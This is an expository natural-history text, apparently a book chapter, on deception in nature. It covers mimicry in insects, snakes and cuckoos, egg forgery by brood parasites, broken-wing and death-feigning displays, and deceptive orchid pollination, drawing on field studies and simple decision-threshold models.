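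Birds that have to learn which prey to avoid may forget much sooner. In *Is temporal synchrony necessary for effective Batesian mimicry?* (2025), Robinson, Novick and colleagues put out replicas of a toxic swallowtail butterfly, its edible mimic and an unrelated edible species in Massachusetts. The site was about 160 kilometres north of the swallowtail's usual range, so few local birds had met one. The researchers painted the swallowtail replicas with a harmless but very bitter chemical. When all three kinds were present together, birds attacked 6 swallowtails, 4 mimics and 15 of the unrelated species. When the researchers put out the mimics one, two or four weeks after the swallowtails, the mimics had no detectable protection.

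Robinson and colleagues had expected mimics to do best a week after the birds' lesson. Their result suggests that birds rely on recent encounters, but there were few attacks, and the overall difference between the timings fell just short of statistical significance. A bitter taste is also a mild punishment. In earlier work in Illinois, where the swallowtail is common, some birds avoided its mimics even when the butterfly was temporarily absent.

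### Why imperfect mimics persist

Many hoverflies look only roughly like wasps, although selection might be expected to perfect a mimic's resemblance to its model if that resemblance is why predators avoid it. The attack rule can explain this if we apply it to each appearance separately.

Suppose a bird gets a brief view of an insect. It has the impression of a thick waist, which 30 per cent of hoverflies and 10 per cent of wasps would give at that distance. If hoverflies and wasps are equally common, an insect that gives this impression is a hoverfly three times out of four. That is still below the 80 per cent threshold, so the bird should leave it alone. In general, if *g* and *h* are the probabilities that a mimic and a model give a certain impression, the bird should attack when

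$$\frac{g}{h} > \frac{(1-f)C}{fB}.$$

With equal numbers of hoverflies and wasps and the same gains and losses as before, a predator benefits from attacking only if the impression is more than four times as likely to come from a hoverfly as from a wasp. Any hoverfly that reliably stays below that ratio is as safe as a perfect mimic, so selection does not favour a closer resemblance. Biologists call this the relaxed selection hypothesis. Sherratt (2002) used a model of this sort in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry* and found little or no further selection for accuracy beyond a certain point if the mimicked species is harmful to attack, or if mimics are rare or poor food.

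Relaxed selection has a good deal of support, the most of the 11 explanations that Kikuchi and Pfennig reviewed. For example, larger hoverflies tend to be better mimics, as expected if a bigger meal makes a bird more willing to risk a sting. Doubling the value of a hoverfly from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 80 to 67 per cent.

Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested how the penalty for attacking a model affects which mimics escape. Thirty people each saw 30 rectangles of blue and yellow pixels and chose whether to attack each one. In models, each pixel was equally likely to be blue or yellow, while mimics ranged from 20 to 80 per cent blue. Attacking a mimic earned a point. Attacking a model lost a point and brought either a mild electric shock or a vibration, depending on the group. The mimics that escaped in the shock group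 were less accurate, differing from the models by about 6 percentage points more than those that escaped in the vibration group. Pike and Burman had also expected the shock group to be better at avoiding models, but they found no clear difference, perhaps because both groups avoided nearly all of them.

Taylor and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that predators can't see the faults, at least for great tits. They scanned real insects and printed a series of forms between flies and a common wasp, some closer to the wasp than any living hoverfly. They trained wild birds by putting mealworms in dishes under printed flies but not under printed wasps. At first the birds chose the two about equally, but after three weeks flies made up 88 per cent of their early choices. The researchers then added the intermediate forms, all with mealworms. After about ten days the birds were choosing the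 wasps later than every intermediate, including those that were 75 per cent wasp.

These birds lost only a moment when they made a mistake, and they could compare the insects side by side. With such a low *C*, even a very good mimic should have little protection. The experiment shows what great tits can do under good conditions, and a bird that faces real stings may have the same ability but less reason, and perhaps less time, to use it. Chittka and Osorio (2007) suggest that a hurried predator could follow a "safety first" policy and avoid anything similar to a dangerous insect. In a virtual ecosystem with human predators, *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity* found that people were more likely to sort prey by a single key trait when the prey were diverse, even though this led to errors.

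Some features also matter less than others. Taylor and colleagues trained 30 newly hatched chicks to expect food with printed images of flies but not with images of wasps. The chicks typically took 0.86 seconds to attack a fly and 1.28 seconds to attack a wasp. When the researchers mixed the two insects' features, wasp-like colour delayed the chicks most clearly. Size had some effect, although the two insects differed in length by only 2 millimetres. Shape and pattern mattered less, so selection may leave these features inaccurate in mimics.

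Other predators are easier to fool. Praying mantises treated an insect halfway between fly and wasp much as they treated a wasp, and crab spiders seemed to do the same. Jumping spiders did so only when the insect was 75 per cent wasp. The comparison with great tits is rough, because the researchers trained the birds with an empty dish and the invertebrates with an unpleasant experience. Still, a hoverfly whose main predators are mantises would gain little from looking more like a wasp.

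Taylor and colleagues found no support for the idea that a crude mimic benefits by resembling several models at once. In a test with two species of wasp, prints intermediate between the two did no better than prints that resembled one wasp just as closely but the other much less. Kikuchi and Pfennig thought another explanation more persuasive for spiders that mimic ants. Many predators avoid ants, but some specialise in eating them, and close mimics seem to be slower to escape from these specialists.

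Some imperfections in mimicry may matter only to people. In the south-eastern United States, red touches yellow on a coral snake and black on its mimic, the scarlet kingsnake, and hikers learn rhymes to remember the difference. Kikuchi and Pfennig conclude that the proportions of red and black are under strong selection but the order of the rings probably isn't.

### Mimics that attract their victims

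In aggressive mimicry, the costly mistake is to respond to the mimic instead of the model. Let *m* be the fraction of apparent mates or meals that are really predators, *B* the value of a genuine one and *C* the cost of meeting a predator. A receiver should approach when

$$m < \frac{B}{B+C}.$$

If *B* is 1 and *C* is 4, approaching is no longer worthwhile once predators make up 20 per cent. With the same values, Batesian mimics are safe until they reach 80 per cent. Aggressive mimics usually have to be rarer than their models because their victims lose so much by being fooled.

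The exception is a victim with little to lose. In the earlier firefly example, a third of the flashes came from predators, so approaching benefits a male on average only if the loss from dying is less than twice the gain from mating. That is possible for a short-lived insect with few chances to mate. Learning helps little, because males that approach a predator are often eaten, and the survivors may have met only real females.

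Mimics can deceive by looking harmless as well as by looking attractive. The cuckoo finch, an African bird, lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the owners to raise its young. *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* reports that female cuckoo finches look more like harmless female weavers than like their own closest relatives. A model of bird vision suggested that one of their hosts, the tawny-flanked prinia, could not tell the two apart by plumage. When researchers placed model birds near nests, prinias were equally aggressive to cuckoo finches and female bishops, a type of weaver, and rejected more eggs after seeing either one. This defence does not require prinias to recognise the parasite, but it wastes effort on harmless neighbours and puts their own eggs at greater risk.

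### Eggs and their forgeries

A host that finds an odd egg in its nest faces a decision like the predator's. It should reject the egg when *p*, the probability that the egg is foreign, exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the loss avoided by removing a parasite and *C* is the loss from removing one of its own eggs. If *B* is three times *C*, the threshold is 25 per cent. Better mimicry lowers *p* for a foreign egg. Hosts can respond by noticing finer differences or by evolving eggs that are harder to copy.

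Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs. Prinias use the difference to reject the parasite's eggs, so selection should favour greater complexity in both species, as the parasite's eggs evolve towards the host's and the host's evolve away. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, measured 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid in Zambia between 1970 and 2020. Complexity increased over the period, but the parasite's eggs did not become detectably better matches. A statistical classifier using complexity alone identified the species correctly for 72 per cent of the older eggs and 70 per cent of the recent ones.

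Dixit and colleagues concluded that both species had evolved at a similar rate. The evidence is stronger for the parasites than for the hosts. The parasites' estimated rate of change was higher, and in one analysis the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The study was correlational, but the obvious alternative explanations fit poorly. The main nest predators are snakes that hunt largely by smell and heat, and a warmer climate should favour fewer markings because markings absorb heat.

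Ten years earlier, Kikuchi and Pfennig knew of no adequate evidence from nature of a model evolving away from its mimic. Such evidence is more likely to be found in eggs than in wasps. Few cuckoo finches can match an unusual prinia egg, so laying one gives the prinia more protection, whereas a wasp loses protection if its pattern is one that birds have not learnt to avoid.

This advantage of rarity helps explain why many hosts have evolved egg "signatures", meaning that each female's eggs look alike but very different from those of other females. Prinia eggs vary continuously, whereas those of the zitting cisticola, another host of the cuckoo finch, fall into six types to the human eye, by colour and markings. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (2026) reports that such distinct types can help hosts avoid mistakes. Parasites' eggs have diversified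 too. Among cuckoos in China, species with more hosts have more egg types, and the common cuckoo has ten, according to *Host Exploitation by Cuckoos in China*, though some of the other species may be less well studied.

Laying variable eggs can partly make up for a host's poor ability to recognise foreign ones. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three hosts of the cuckoo finch. The more variable a host's eggs were, the worse it was at telling foreign eggs from its own.

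Individual egg markings, or signatures, can defeat even excellent mimicry. The African cuckoo lays in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo, and people sometimes fail to recognise its egg until it hatches. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, found that a classifier using colour and pattern correctly identified only 65 per cent of cuckoo eggs and 67 per cent of drongo eggs, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. A drongo therefore can't learn a reliable rule for what a cuckoo's egg looks like, but it can still compare each egg with its own.

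To see how well drongos do this, Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 clutches with another drongo's egg, chosen where possible to be a close match. The drongos rejected 76 of the foreign eggs. In six nests, a drongo removed one of its own eggs, either instead of the foreign egg or along with it. The researchers then used these results to simulate real cuckoo eggs in randomly chosen nests. They predicted that drongos would reject 93.7 per cent of the cuckoo eggs, but only 35.9 per cent if every drongo and every cuckoo laid the average egg of its species. The exact percentages are uncertain because the simulation used just 28 cuckoo eggs, but the difference between them is large.

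At that rate, a cuckoo that lays 20 eggs a year would have about 1.3 accepted. Only a fifth of drongo nests in the area survive, so she would have one surviving chick every four years on average. African cuckoos are nevertheless fairly common. Lund and colleagues suggest that the cuckoos may live long enough to make up for this low success rate, or that the drongos at this site are unusually well defended and cuckoos keep arriving from places where the hosts are easier to fool.

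## Feigned injury and feigned death

Many parent birds act injured when a fox, a dog or a person comes near the nest. The best-known example is the killdeer, a North American plover that nests on open ground. Deane (1944) described the display in *The Broken-wing Behavior of the Killdeer*, based on visits to nesting pairs.

The sitting bird usually left its nest when Deane was about 45 metres away. It crouched and ran, fast and silently, to the far corner of the field. The pair only called and flew about unless Deane approached the nest. When he did, one bird landed about six metres from him and ran at him with its wings half open, calling loudly. Then it turned its back, exposing its bright orange-brown rump feathers, and dropped to the ground with its tail spread. One wing beat against the soil while the other twisted up over its back.

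The bird watched Deane as it did this. When he followed, it ran about two metres with its wings hanging and its body leaning to one side, then crouched and began again. Sometimes it squatted behind a plant and shuffled about as if settling on eggs, though there were none. The display ends when the predator is far enough from the nest. The killdeer then makes a sudden "recovery" and flies off (Carr 2024, *"Broken Wing" display in female Killdeer*).

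The struggles of a bird with a real broken wing are a cue, because they did not evolve to inform predators. The killdeer's display is a signal that imitates these struggles, so its model is an injured bird of its own species. Other birds have different models. Stanford University's *Distraction Displays* describes the "rodent run" of the purple sandpiper, in which the bird drags its wings and looks like a small mammal running away.

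A cow might tread on a bird's eggs but won't eat them, and it has no interest in an injured bird. Deane once saw a killdeer stay at its nest until a cow was about three metres away, then run at the cow, fly up and hit it on the muzzle. The cow shied and missed the nest by almost two metres. A bird could inherit one response to cattle and another to dogs, so matching the response to the animal need not involve training and intelligence, although Deane thought it must.

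### Which birds feign injury

For *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution*, de Framond, Brumm and colleagues (2022) searched the literature and surveyed ornithologists and birdwatchers. They found records of the display in 285 species, from 172 genera and 52 families. These include some ducks, quail and warblers as well as plovers and other shorebirds, with which ornithologists often associated the display. These groups are so scattered across the family tree of birds that the display has probably evolved several times. It seems to be absent from the large group that includes trogons, kingfishers, woodpeckers and hornbills, nearly all of which nest in holes.

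De Framond and colleagues matched each of the 285 species with its closest available relative that had no record of the display. They then tested 16 traits, using a method that accounts for similarities between related species, and found that eight were associated with the display.

| Trait | The display is more likely in species that | Predicted? | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | breed farther from the equator | Yes | < 0.001 |
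| Nest cover | have exposed nests | Yes | < 0.001 |
| Incubation period | incubate for a shorter time | Yes | 0.032 |
| Incubating parents | have only one | Yes | 0.036 |
| Habitat | live in denser vegetation | No | 0.022 |
| Broods per season | raise more than one | No | 0.039 |
| Young | have altricial chicks, which hatch helpless | No | 0.051 |
| Mobbing | attack or harass nest predators | No | 0.059 |

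The last two traits just miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but de Framond and colleagues counted them because they had set theirs at 0.1. The other eight traits showed no association: body mass, nesting in colonies, nest height, the physical protection the nest gives, how conspicuous it is, the number of eggs, their weight relative to the parent's, and lifespan.

Latitude had the strongest effect. Predators that hunt on the ground by day, the kind a flapping bird can lead away, are probably more common in temperate regions than in the tropics.

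The habitat result was surprising because birds in open country can see a predator early and leave the nest before displaying. The difference is small: the display was recorded in 47 per cent of species in the most open habitats and 51 per cent of those in the densest. Perhaps birds in dense vegetation notice predators too late to slip away unseen. The prediction about young was weaker from the start because it rested on the fame of shorebirds, whose chicks are precocial, meaning they can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching. The result for broods may be a side effect of the number of incubating parents, since species that raise several broods a season often have only one.

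These percentages do not show how common the display is among birds, because the sample was chosen so that about half its species display. Nobody has reported the display in the other half, though some of those species may well perform it unobserved. A year after the survey appeared, for example, *First description of injury feigning behavior in Godlewski's buntings* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added another species to those known to display.

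Records of the display are more likely to be missing for species that few people have studied, so the gaps may bias the associations as well as weaken them. The comparison of altricial and precocial species used only the 440 or so species with enough data, and at least 60 per cent of each group displayed. The species excluded for lack of data were therefore mostly ones with no record of the display, as we would expect if some of them had received little attention.

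De Framond and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, first without tropical species, which are less well studied, and then with only species whose clutch size was known, since anyone who counts the eggs has to approach the nest and should provoke a display. All the associations held except the one with mobbing, which was already the most doubtful because the researchers also inferred the absence of mobbing from a lack of reports. A species whose nests people have watched closely is likely to have records of both behaviours. Missing records are a poorer explanation for the habitat result, since displays should be harder to see in dense vegetation.

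### Does the display save nests?

Gómez-Serrano monitored Kentish plovers on three beaches in eastern Spain. For *Deceiving predators* (Gómez-Serrano and López-López, 2016), an observer walked up to each nest, stood beside it for two minutes and scored each parent's behaviour. A bird scored 0 if it was absent or left early, and 6 if it lay on the ground within ten metres, beating its wings or holding them out as if exhausted.

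Among the 225 nests in the analysis, those with bolder females survived longer. In the best-fitting model, each extra point on a female's highest score multiplied the odds that her nest would survive another day by about 1.7. For a nest with a 98 per cent chance of surviving each day, one extra point would raise the chance of lasting 31 days from 53 to 69 per cent.

The study was correlational, so the result has other possible explanations. Nests that last longer get more visits, which give the female more chances to score highly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because her average score also predicted survival. Parents had also deserted more than a third of the failed nests, and a bird about to desert has little reason to defend its eggs. The main predators were gulls and mammals, especially hedgehogs, which hunt mostly at night. Plovers seldom use distraction displays against birds,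 and a hedgehog in the dark is unlikely to notice one. A bold display may partly indicate that a parent is attentive in other ways.

*Antipredator Behavior and Breeding Success in Greater Golden-Plover and Eurasian Dotterel* (Byrkjedal 1987) compared types of display on a Norwegian mountain plateau where foxes, ravens and gulls took eggs. An estimated 54 per cent of golden-plover nests survived if the parent displayed on the ground, against 27 per cent if it displayed only in flight. For dotterels, another plover, the figures were 88 and 2 per cent. The samples were only 20 and 17 nests, so the exact sizes of these differences mean little, but the results fit the idea that a predator is more interested in a bird that seems unable to fly.

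A parent can sometimes protect its nest better by leaving early than by staying to display. In both of Byrkjedal's species, nests survived better if the parent sometimes crept away before the observer came close. For dotterels that did this, estimated nest survival was 79 per cent, against 51 per cent for those that always sat tight until flushed. A sitting parent can also give the nest away. *Incubating parents serve as visual cues to predators in Kentish plover* reports that predators were more likely to attack nests with a decoy parent on them.

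Smith and Edwards (2018), in *Deceptive nest defence in ground-nesting birds and the risk of intermediate strategies*, built a simple model of when a bird should leave its nest as a predator approaches. A bird that leaves when predators are farther away leaves more often, because the probability that a predator comes within a given distance of the nest rises with the square of that distance. But a more distant predator is less likely to see where the bird came from. They assumed that a predator always finds the nest if the bird leaves at 5 metres and never finds it if the bird leaves at 100 metres.

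If a predator is somewhere within 125 metres, a bird that flushes at 10 metres has about a 0.6 per cent chance of giving away its nest. The risk peaks at about 10 per cent when the bird flushes at 67 metres, then falls to 3 per cent at 95 metres. A bird should therefore slip away very early or sit tight, and if it sits tight it needs a way to lure away a predator that has come close.

Smith and Edwards studied 100 sandpiper and phalarope nests in Arctic Canada. They found that predation was highest at nests where the parent left at an intermediate distance from an approaching threat, and that birds that left at short distances displayed more intensely. The evidence that leaving early is safe was thin, because only three birds left at more than 80 metres. These species hide their nests in vegetation, which may keep the parents from seeing a predator in time to leave early.

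### The parent's risk

A parent that displays puts itself in danger for the sake of its current brood. Let *b* be the number of offspring that the brood will contribute to the next generation if it survives the encounter. It survives with probability *s*₁ if the parent displays and *s*₀ if not. The display adds *d* to the parent's risk of death, and a parent that lives can expect *F* more offspring from later broods. Displaying benefits the parent if

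$$(s_1 - s_0)\,b > dF.$$

In an invented example, *b* is 1, *F* is 2 and the display raises the brood's chance of survival from 40 to 70 per cent, an expected gain of 0.3 offspring. If the display carries a 5 per cent risk of death, the expected loss is 0.1 offspring. The parent should therefore display unless the risk exceeds 15 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the brood can survive without the dead parent. If the brood always dies too, the loss becomes *d*(*F* + *s*₁*b*), and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 11 per cent. Single parents should therefore be more cautious, yet species with one incubating parent are somewhat more likely to display. This may be because feigning injury is less dangerous for a lone bird than fighting, while two birds can drive off some predators by attacking together.

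Birds that feign injury risk being killed, though the size of that risk is unknown. In *Fatal antipredator behavior of a Killdeer*, Brunton (1986) describes watching a red fox come within two metres of a sitting killdeer before the bird reacted. The killdeer ran at the fox in a threatening posture, then turned and began to feign injury, and the fox pounced and killed it. The encounter took about 30 seconds, and by the afternoon something had destroyed the eggs. Brunton knew of no earlier record of a predator killing a bird that was trying to distract it. Gómez-Serrano and López-López mention three Kentish plovers that died while displaying. A dog caught one and kestrels took the other two, so a display aimed at one predator can also attract another.

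Within a species, parents seem to respond to the value of the brood and the danger to it. *Brood defence in a precocial species* reports that red grouse gave high-risk displays more often where there were more predators and when they had more chicks. Across species, however, De Framond and colleagues found no sign that those with larger clutches or shorter lives were more likely to display. They concluded that predation has shaped the evolution of the display more than the value of a single brood has. But the longest recorded life of a species is a crude measure of *F*, and clutch size is a poor guide to how many of the young will survive to breed.

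### Why predators keep following

Predators that follow a displaying bird usually lose both the bird and the nest, so selection and learning might be expected to stop them. They may continue partly because birds that look injured are worth chasing. As with the attack threshold for wasps and hoverflies, a predator can be wrong most of the time and still gain. If a fox gains 10 units of benefit from catching an adult plover and loses 0.5 units in a short chase, it should follow whenever it can catch more than 5 per cent of such birds. The birds caught would include any healthy bird that lets the predator get too close, as Brunton's killdeer did.

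The calculation changes if the fox realises there is a nest nearby. A search with a 10 per cent chance of finding eggs worth 4 would bring in 0.4 on average, so the fox should follow the bird only if its chance of a catch exceeded 9 per cent. A fox that understood the display could do better by ignoring the bird if few birds were really injured and the eggs were not too hard to find.

A fox may have little opportunity to learn that a bird feigning injury has a nest nearby. Ground-nesting birds display for only part of the year, and a fox may meet few of them. A failed chase is also poor evidence of a trick, since healthy prey often escape. To discover the nest, the fox would have to let an apparently easy meal go and search the ground instead, usually for nothing, so chasing the bird is probably the better choice for a young predator.

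These explanations imply that the display should work less well where predators meet it often. Smith and Edwards point out that predators may learn to associate such displays with a nest. If many did, the display would be worse than useless, because it would alert them to the nest. This is negative frequency dependence again, but the predator's experience matters as well as the proportion of false signals. A predator that has never found a nest after seeing the display may keep following the bird even if almost every injured-looking bird is healthy.

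### Conflicting impulses or a purposeful act

Many ornithologists once thought the injury display resulted from two conflicting impulses. On this view, a parent bird near a predator is driven both to flee and to defend its nest, and if neither impulse is stronger, it may flap about helplessly. The bird isn't trying to lead the predator anywhere, so its movements should have no particular direction.

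Some observations fit this account. Brunton's killdeer threatened the fox just before feigning injury. Deane once found a killdeer standing in front of its nest with its wings spread, much as it would for a cow, and thought a newly hatched egg had caused "the wrong type of display". But how the display began may not explain why it persists. If a confused bird's flapping drew predators away, selection could have favoured birds that flapped more convincingly and in better places.

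The ethologist Carolyn Ristau tested whether the broken-wing display leads intruders away from the nest or young, mainly with piping plovers on an island off Virginia. People walked about near the birds' eggs or young and sometimes followed a displaying parent. In 44 of 45 displays, following the bird to where it finished would have taken the person farther from the nest or young. In all 13 cases in which a bird flew before displaying, it landed closer to the person, and in 11 of them it moved nearer the centre of the person's view. A conflict between attacking and escaping could explain why a bird approached, but it wouldn't explain why the bird moved to where it was easier to see.

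Ristau also asked whether the birds monitored the intruder. This was difficult to judge from their gaze because their eyes are on the sides of the head, although photographs and videos showed displaying plovers looking back over their shoulders. The birds' responses to whether the person followed were better evidence. When the person did not follow, the bird stopped and approached again in 17 of 31 cases, and in another 9 it kept displaying or displayed more intensely. When the person did follow, the bird never approached again, but there were only five such cases.

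Other plovers behave similarly. Byrkjedal saw dotterels in Norway return and display again when he didn't follow them. In 1989, he reported that some lesser golden-plovers in Canada ran or flew to a spot between the intruder and the nest before they displayed.

In another of Ristau's experiments, one person walked past a plover's nest looking towards the dunes where it lay, and another walked past looking out to sea. Plovers stayed off the nest longer when the person faced the dunes. They might have been responding to the direction of the head or body instead of the eyes, but either would help them judge what a predator has noticed.

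Ristau concluded that a plover wants to lead the intruder away. The evidence rules out random flapping. It is consistent with a bird that has that goal, but also with one that follows a few inherited or learnt rules, such as "display where the intruder can see you" and "go back if it stops following". Neither explanation requires the highest of Mitchell's levels, at which the deceiver acts on what another animal believes. Ristau herself pointed out a difficulty with placing plovers at that level. A bird that understood the trick should avoid showing that it is healthy, but a plover whose display has failed walks normally or flies back to the intruder.

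### Feigned death

Unlike feigned injury, which invites a predator to attack, feigned death seems to make it stop. Young Virginia opossums lie limp and motionless when threatened, and many insects do something similar. Humphreys and Ruxton (2018), in *A review of thanatosis (death feigning) as an anti-predator behaviour*, prefer the term tonic immobility, which describes the behaviour without suggesting a purpose. It usually comes late in an attack, often after the predator has touched the prey. It may inhibit further attacks or make the predator less inclined to keep subduing its prey, which could then escape.

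The best evidence that feigning death saves lives comes from selective breeding. *The evolutionary origin of near-death experiences* describes an experiment in which Takahisa Miyatake and colleagues selected red flour beetles for their ability to feign death. After ten generations, these beetles survived encounters with a jumping spider significantly more often than beetles that were poor at it. The experiment shows that the behaviour is heritable and suggests that it protects the beetles, although selection may also have changed other traits that affect survival.

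Feigned death may protect prey without making a predator think it is dead. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* explains that immobility could work simply by removing the movements that provoke an attack. The ethologist Gordon Burghardt, however, argued that the eastern hognose snake, whose performance is longer and more flexible, wants the predator to believe it is dead. The same behaviour could deceive one predator and not another. A spider that attacks only what moves has not been misled about whether a beetle is alive. But if a predator avoids dead animals because they may be rotten, a snake that plays dead benefits from a response that evolved for real carcasses, and Birch's definition would count that as deception.

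## Flowers that advertise a reward they do not give

Most flowers that attract insects feed them, usually with nectar, and the insects carry pollen from plant to plant. Some flowers attract insects but give them nothing. Deceptive pollination occurs in at least 32 families of flowering plants, but about 87 per cent of the deceptive species are orchids (Francisco and Ascensão, 2024, *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)*).

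### What the flowers imitate

The most common method is generalised food deception. The flower has a colour, shape or scent common among nectar-bearing flowers, and it attracts hungry insects without closely resembling any one species. Ackerman, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the various contrivances by which orchids are pollinated*, explain that such orchids exploit preferences insects are born with. As with the crab spiders that lure honeybees, most definitions count this as deception if insects have those preferences because flowers with those traits usually contain food.

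Other orchids mimic one particular rewarding plant, the model, which flowers nearby. Botanists call this Batesian mimicry too, although the insects approach the model instead of avoiding it. The two kinds of food deception can be hard to tell apart, because some orchids roughly resemble a whole group of similar flowers.

In brood-site deception, the flower resembles a place where an insect would lay its eggs, such as a mushroom, dung or carrion. The victims are mostly female flies. One Chinese slipper orchid attracts a hoverfly this way, a type of fly known for deceiving birds.

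In sexual deception, the flower imitates a female insect, and males pollinate it as they try to mate with it. Many of the known cases are in *Ophrys*, an orchid genus of Europe and the Mediterranean. Like other orchids, *Ophrys* flowers hold their pollen in packets called pollinia, which stick to the male and travel with him to the next flower.

Scent brings the male to the flower. An *Ophrys* flower gives off more than 100 compounds, but only a small group, which resemble the female's sex pheromone, trigger mating behaviour, so the flower doesn't need to match the female's whole scent.

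Most *Ophrys* species attract solitary bees, but the mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, attracts males of a solitary wasp, *Dasyscolia ciliata*. The female wasp's scent signal consists of a few small molecules: aldehydes, ethyl esters and three rare acids. Two of the acids have mirror-image forms, which the signal contains in specific ratios. The orchid's scent copies this signal but also contains many compounds that the signal lacks.

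Francisco and Ascensão found a scent gland at the tip of the mirror orchid's lip, the modified petal on which the male wasp lands, but nobody yet knows which part of the lip makes the wasp-like compounds. They also compared the flower with female wasps under the microscope and found that two shiny black bumps on the flower resemble the plates covering the bases of the wasp's wings, and that some nearby ridges roughly match the wing veins. These likenesses may help keep a male on the flower once he arrives, but the comparison cannot show which of them he notices.

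Mating signals differ between insect species, so a flower that copies one species' signal usually attracts only that species. Ackerman and colleagues found that sexually deceptive orchids typically have one known pollinator, whereas orchids that imitate food average between one and two.

### How many orchids deceive

Ackerman and colleagues used records from 1,211 publications to establish how 2,063 orchid species attract pollinators. Of these species, 951 (46 per cent) use deception. Among the deceptive species, 60 per cent use food deception and 38 per cent use sexual deception. There were only 11 reports of brood-site deception.

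Earlier estimates of the deceptive share were 33 per cent in 1966, 25 per cent in 1993 and 36 per cent in 2011, and recent papers still often repeat the figure of a third. The number of species with data has grown fivefold since the 1966 estimate. The 46 per cent figure excludes orchids that only pollinate themselves, about 19 per cent of those studied, because they don't need to attract insects. Including them lowers the deceptive share to about 37 per cent.

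The studied species are also a poor sample of the family. Botanists have data on half of Europe's orchids but only 6 per cent of those in tropical Asia. Orchids that grow on other plants make up about 72 per cent of the family but only half of the database, and they are more likely than ground-dwelling orchids to give rewards. More than half of the sexually deceptive species with known pollinators belong to *Ophrys*, a genus in which experts recognise anywhere from 10 to 353 species. Counting only ten would lower the share of deceptive species from 46 to about 41 per cent.

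Filling other gaps in the data could raise the figure. Botanists know the pollinators of ten of the 1,158 species in the tropical American genus *Lepanthes*, and all ten species deceive male fungus gnats. If the rest do the same, that one genus has more deceptive species than the whole database. Ackerman and colleagues had no record of sexual deception in North America, but *Corallorhiza striata is the first example of a pseudocopulatory orchid* (2026) describes a case there in a leafless orchid that deceives an ichneumon wasp.

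Chemists have found nanograms of sugar in flowers that had seemed to contain none. Ackerman and colleagues counted these flowers as rewarding, but an amount that is enough for a gnat may be worthless to a large bee.

### Why a plant would withhold nectar

Deceptive orchids get fewer visits than rewarding ones. Ackerman and colleagues cite earlier work in which insects pollinated an average of 37 per cent of flowers in rewarding species and 21 per cent in species without rewards.

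A plant that makes no nectar can put the sugar into growth or seeds instead. It loses few visits if its neighbours still make nectar, because an insect often has to probe a flower to find that it is empty. In at least two orchids, *Rodriguezia granadensis* and *Caladenia nobilis*, some plants produce nectar and others in the same population do not. Each species therefore mixes honest and deceptive signallers, though a count of the two types cannot show whether the mixture is stable or one type is replacing the other.

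The other likely benefit is cross-pollination. An insect that finds no nectar is more likely to leave and take the pollen to another plant, whereas one that finds nectar tends to try the next flower on the same plant and carry the plant's own pollen there. About 88 per cent of the orchids tested can fertilise themselves, but the resulting seeds are often poorer.

Suppose that 100 flowers on rewarding plants produce 37 fruits, and 100 flowers on nectarless plants produce 21, all 21 from cross-pollination. If half of the 37 fruits come from the plant's own pollen, and each of those is worth only 30 per cent as much as a cross-pollinated fruit, the 37 are equivalent to about 24 cross-pollinated fruits. Cross-pollination would then reduce the nectarless plants' disadvantage from 16 fruits to about 3, and a modest saving of sugar could offset the rest.

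However, the two fruiting rates come from different species, which differ in many ways besides nectar. Experiments that add nectar to flowers with little or none are a better test. In some of these, the extra nectar brought no more visits or fruits. In others, it increased pollination between flowers on the same plant and reduced the production of viable seeds. Insects could not tell in advance which plants had added nectar, so visits might have risen more if the whole population had produced it. But selection depends on how a single plant with nectar does compared with its nectarless neighbours, and the experiments test this.

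Orchids also have other ways to avoid their own pollen. Darwin noticed that when an insect removes the pollinia of the pyramidal orchid, *Anacamptis pyramidalis*, they bend into position only after a delay, which gives the insect time to move to another plant. Yet this orchid has no nectar (Sasso, Cafasso and colleagues, 2026, *More Than Color*), so cross-pollination may be only part of the reason its flowers are empty.

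### Do rare forms do better?

Deceptive orchids often vary in colour or scent within a population. In 1975 the biologist Bernd Heinrich suggested that this variation makes it harder for insects to learn to avoid them. A bee that has found several yellow flowers empty may avoid yellow but still try purple. If most of the orchids are yellow, more bees will have learnt to avoid yellow, and the purple plants should do better. Such an advantage for the rarer colour, called negative frequency dependence, could keep both colours in the population.

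Bees learn in the way Heinrich's idea requires. Aguiar, Giurfa and Sazima (2020), in *A cognitive analysis of deceptive pollination*, tested free-flying stingless bees in Brazil on artificial flowers in the colours of *Ionopsis utricularioides*, a nectarless orchid that ranges from white to purple. During training, grey flowers held sugar solution and white flowers (purple for half of the bees) held water. The researchers then gave 36 of the bees a choice between the colour that had held water and the other orchid colour, which they had not met in training, and 29 chose the new colour.

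The new colour had to differ enough from the old one, though. In a second experiment, 16 bees learnt that white flowers were empty and then chose between white, lilac and purple. Eleven chose purple, three lilac and two white. Bees trained to avoid lilac showed no clear preference among the three colours, so a rare form that closely resembles the common one may gain little.

Colour variety also kept bees searching for longer. In a patch of eight empty flowers of one colour, they visited an average of 2.6 flowers and left after 26 seconds. When half were white and half purple, they visited 5.2 flowers and stayed for 110 seconds. The two colours were equally common, so this doesn't show that rare forms do better, and a mixed population could benefit all its members without favouring either colour.

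To test whether a flower colour does better when it is rare, researchers have to vary how common it is. In 2001, Gigord, Macnair and Smithson set out plots with different proportions of the yellow and purple forms of *Dactylorhiza sambucina*, a nectarless orchid that relies on bumblebees for pollination. They found that each colour did worse as it became more common. Braunschmid and Dötterl (2020), in *Does the Rarity of a Flower’s Scent Phenotype in a Deceptive Orchid*, point out that the two colours differed in fruit set only when one of them made up 10 or 90 per cent of the plants, and not at 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Selection of this kind might keep a very rare colour from disappearing, but it would not hold the population close to any particular ratio.

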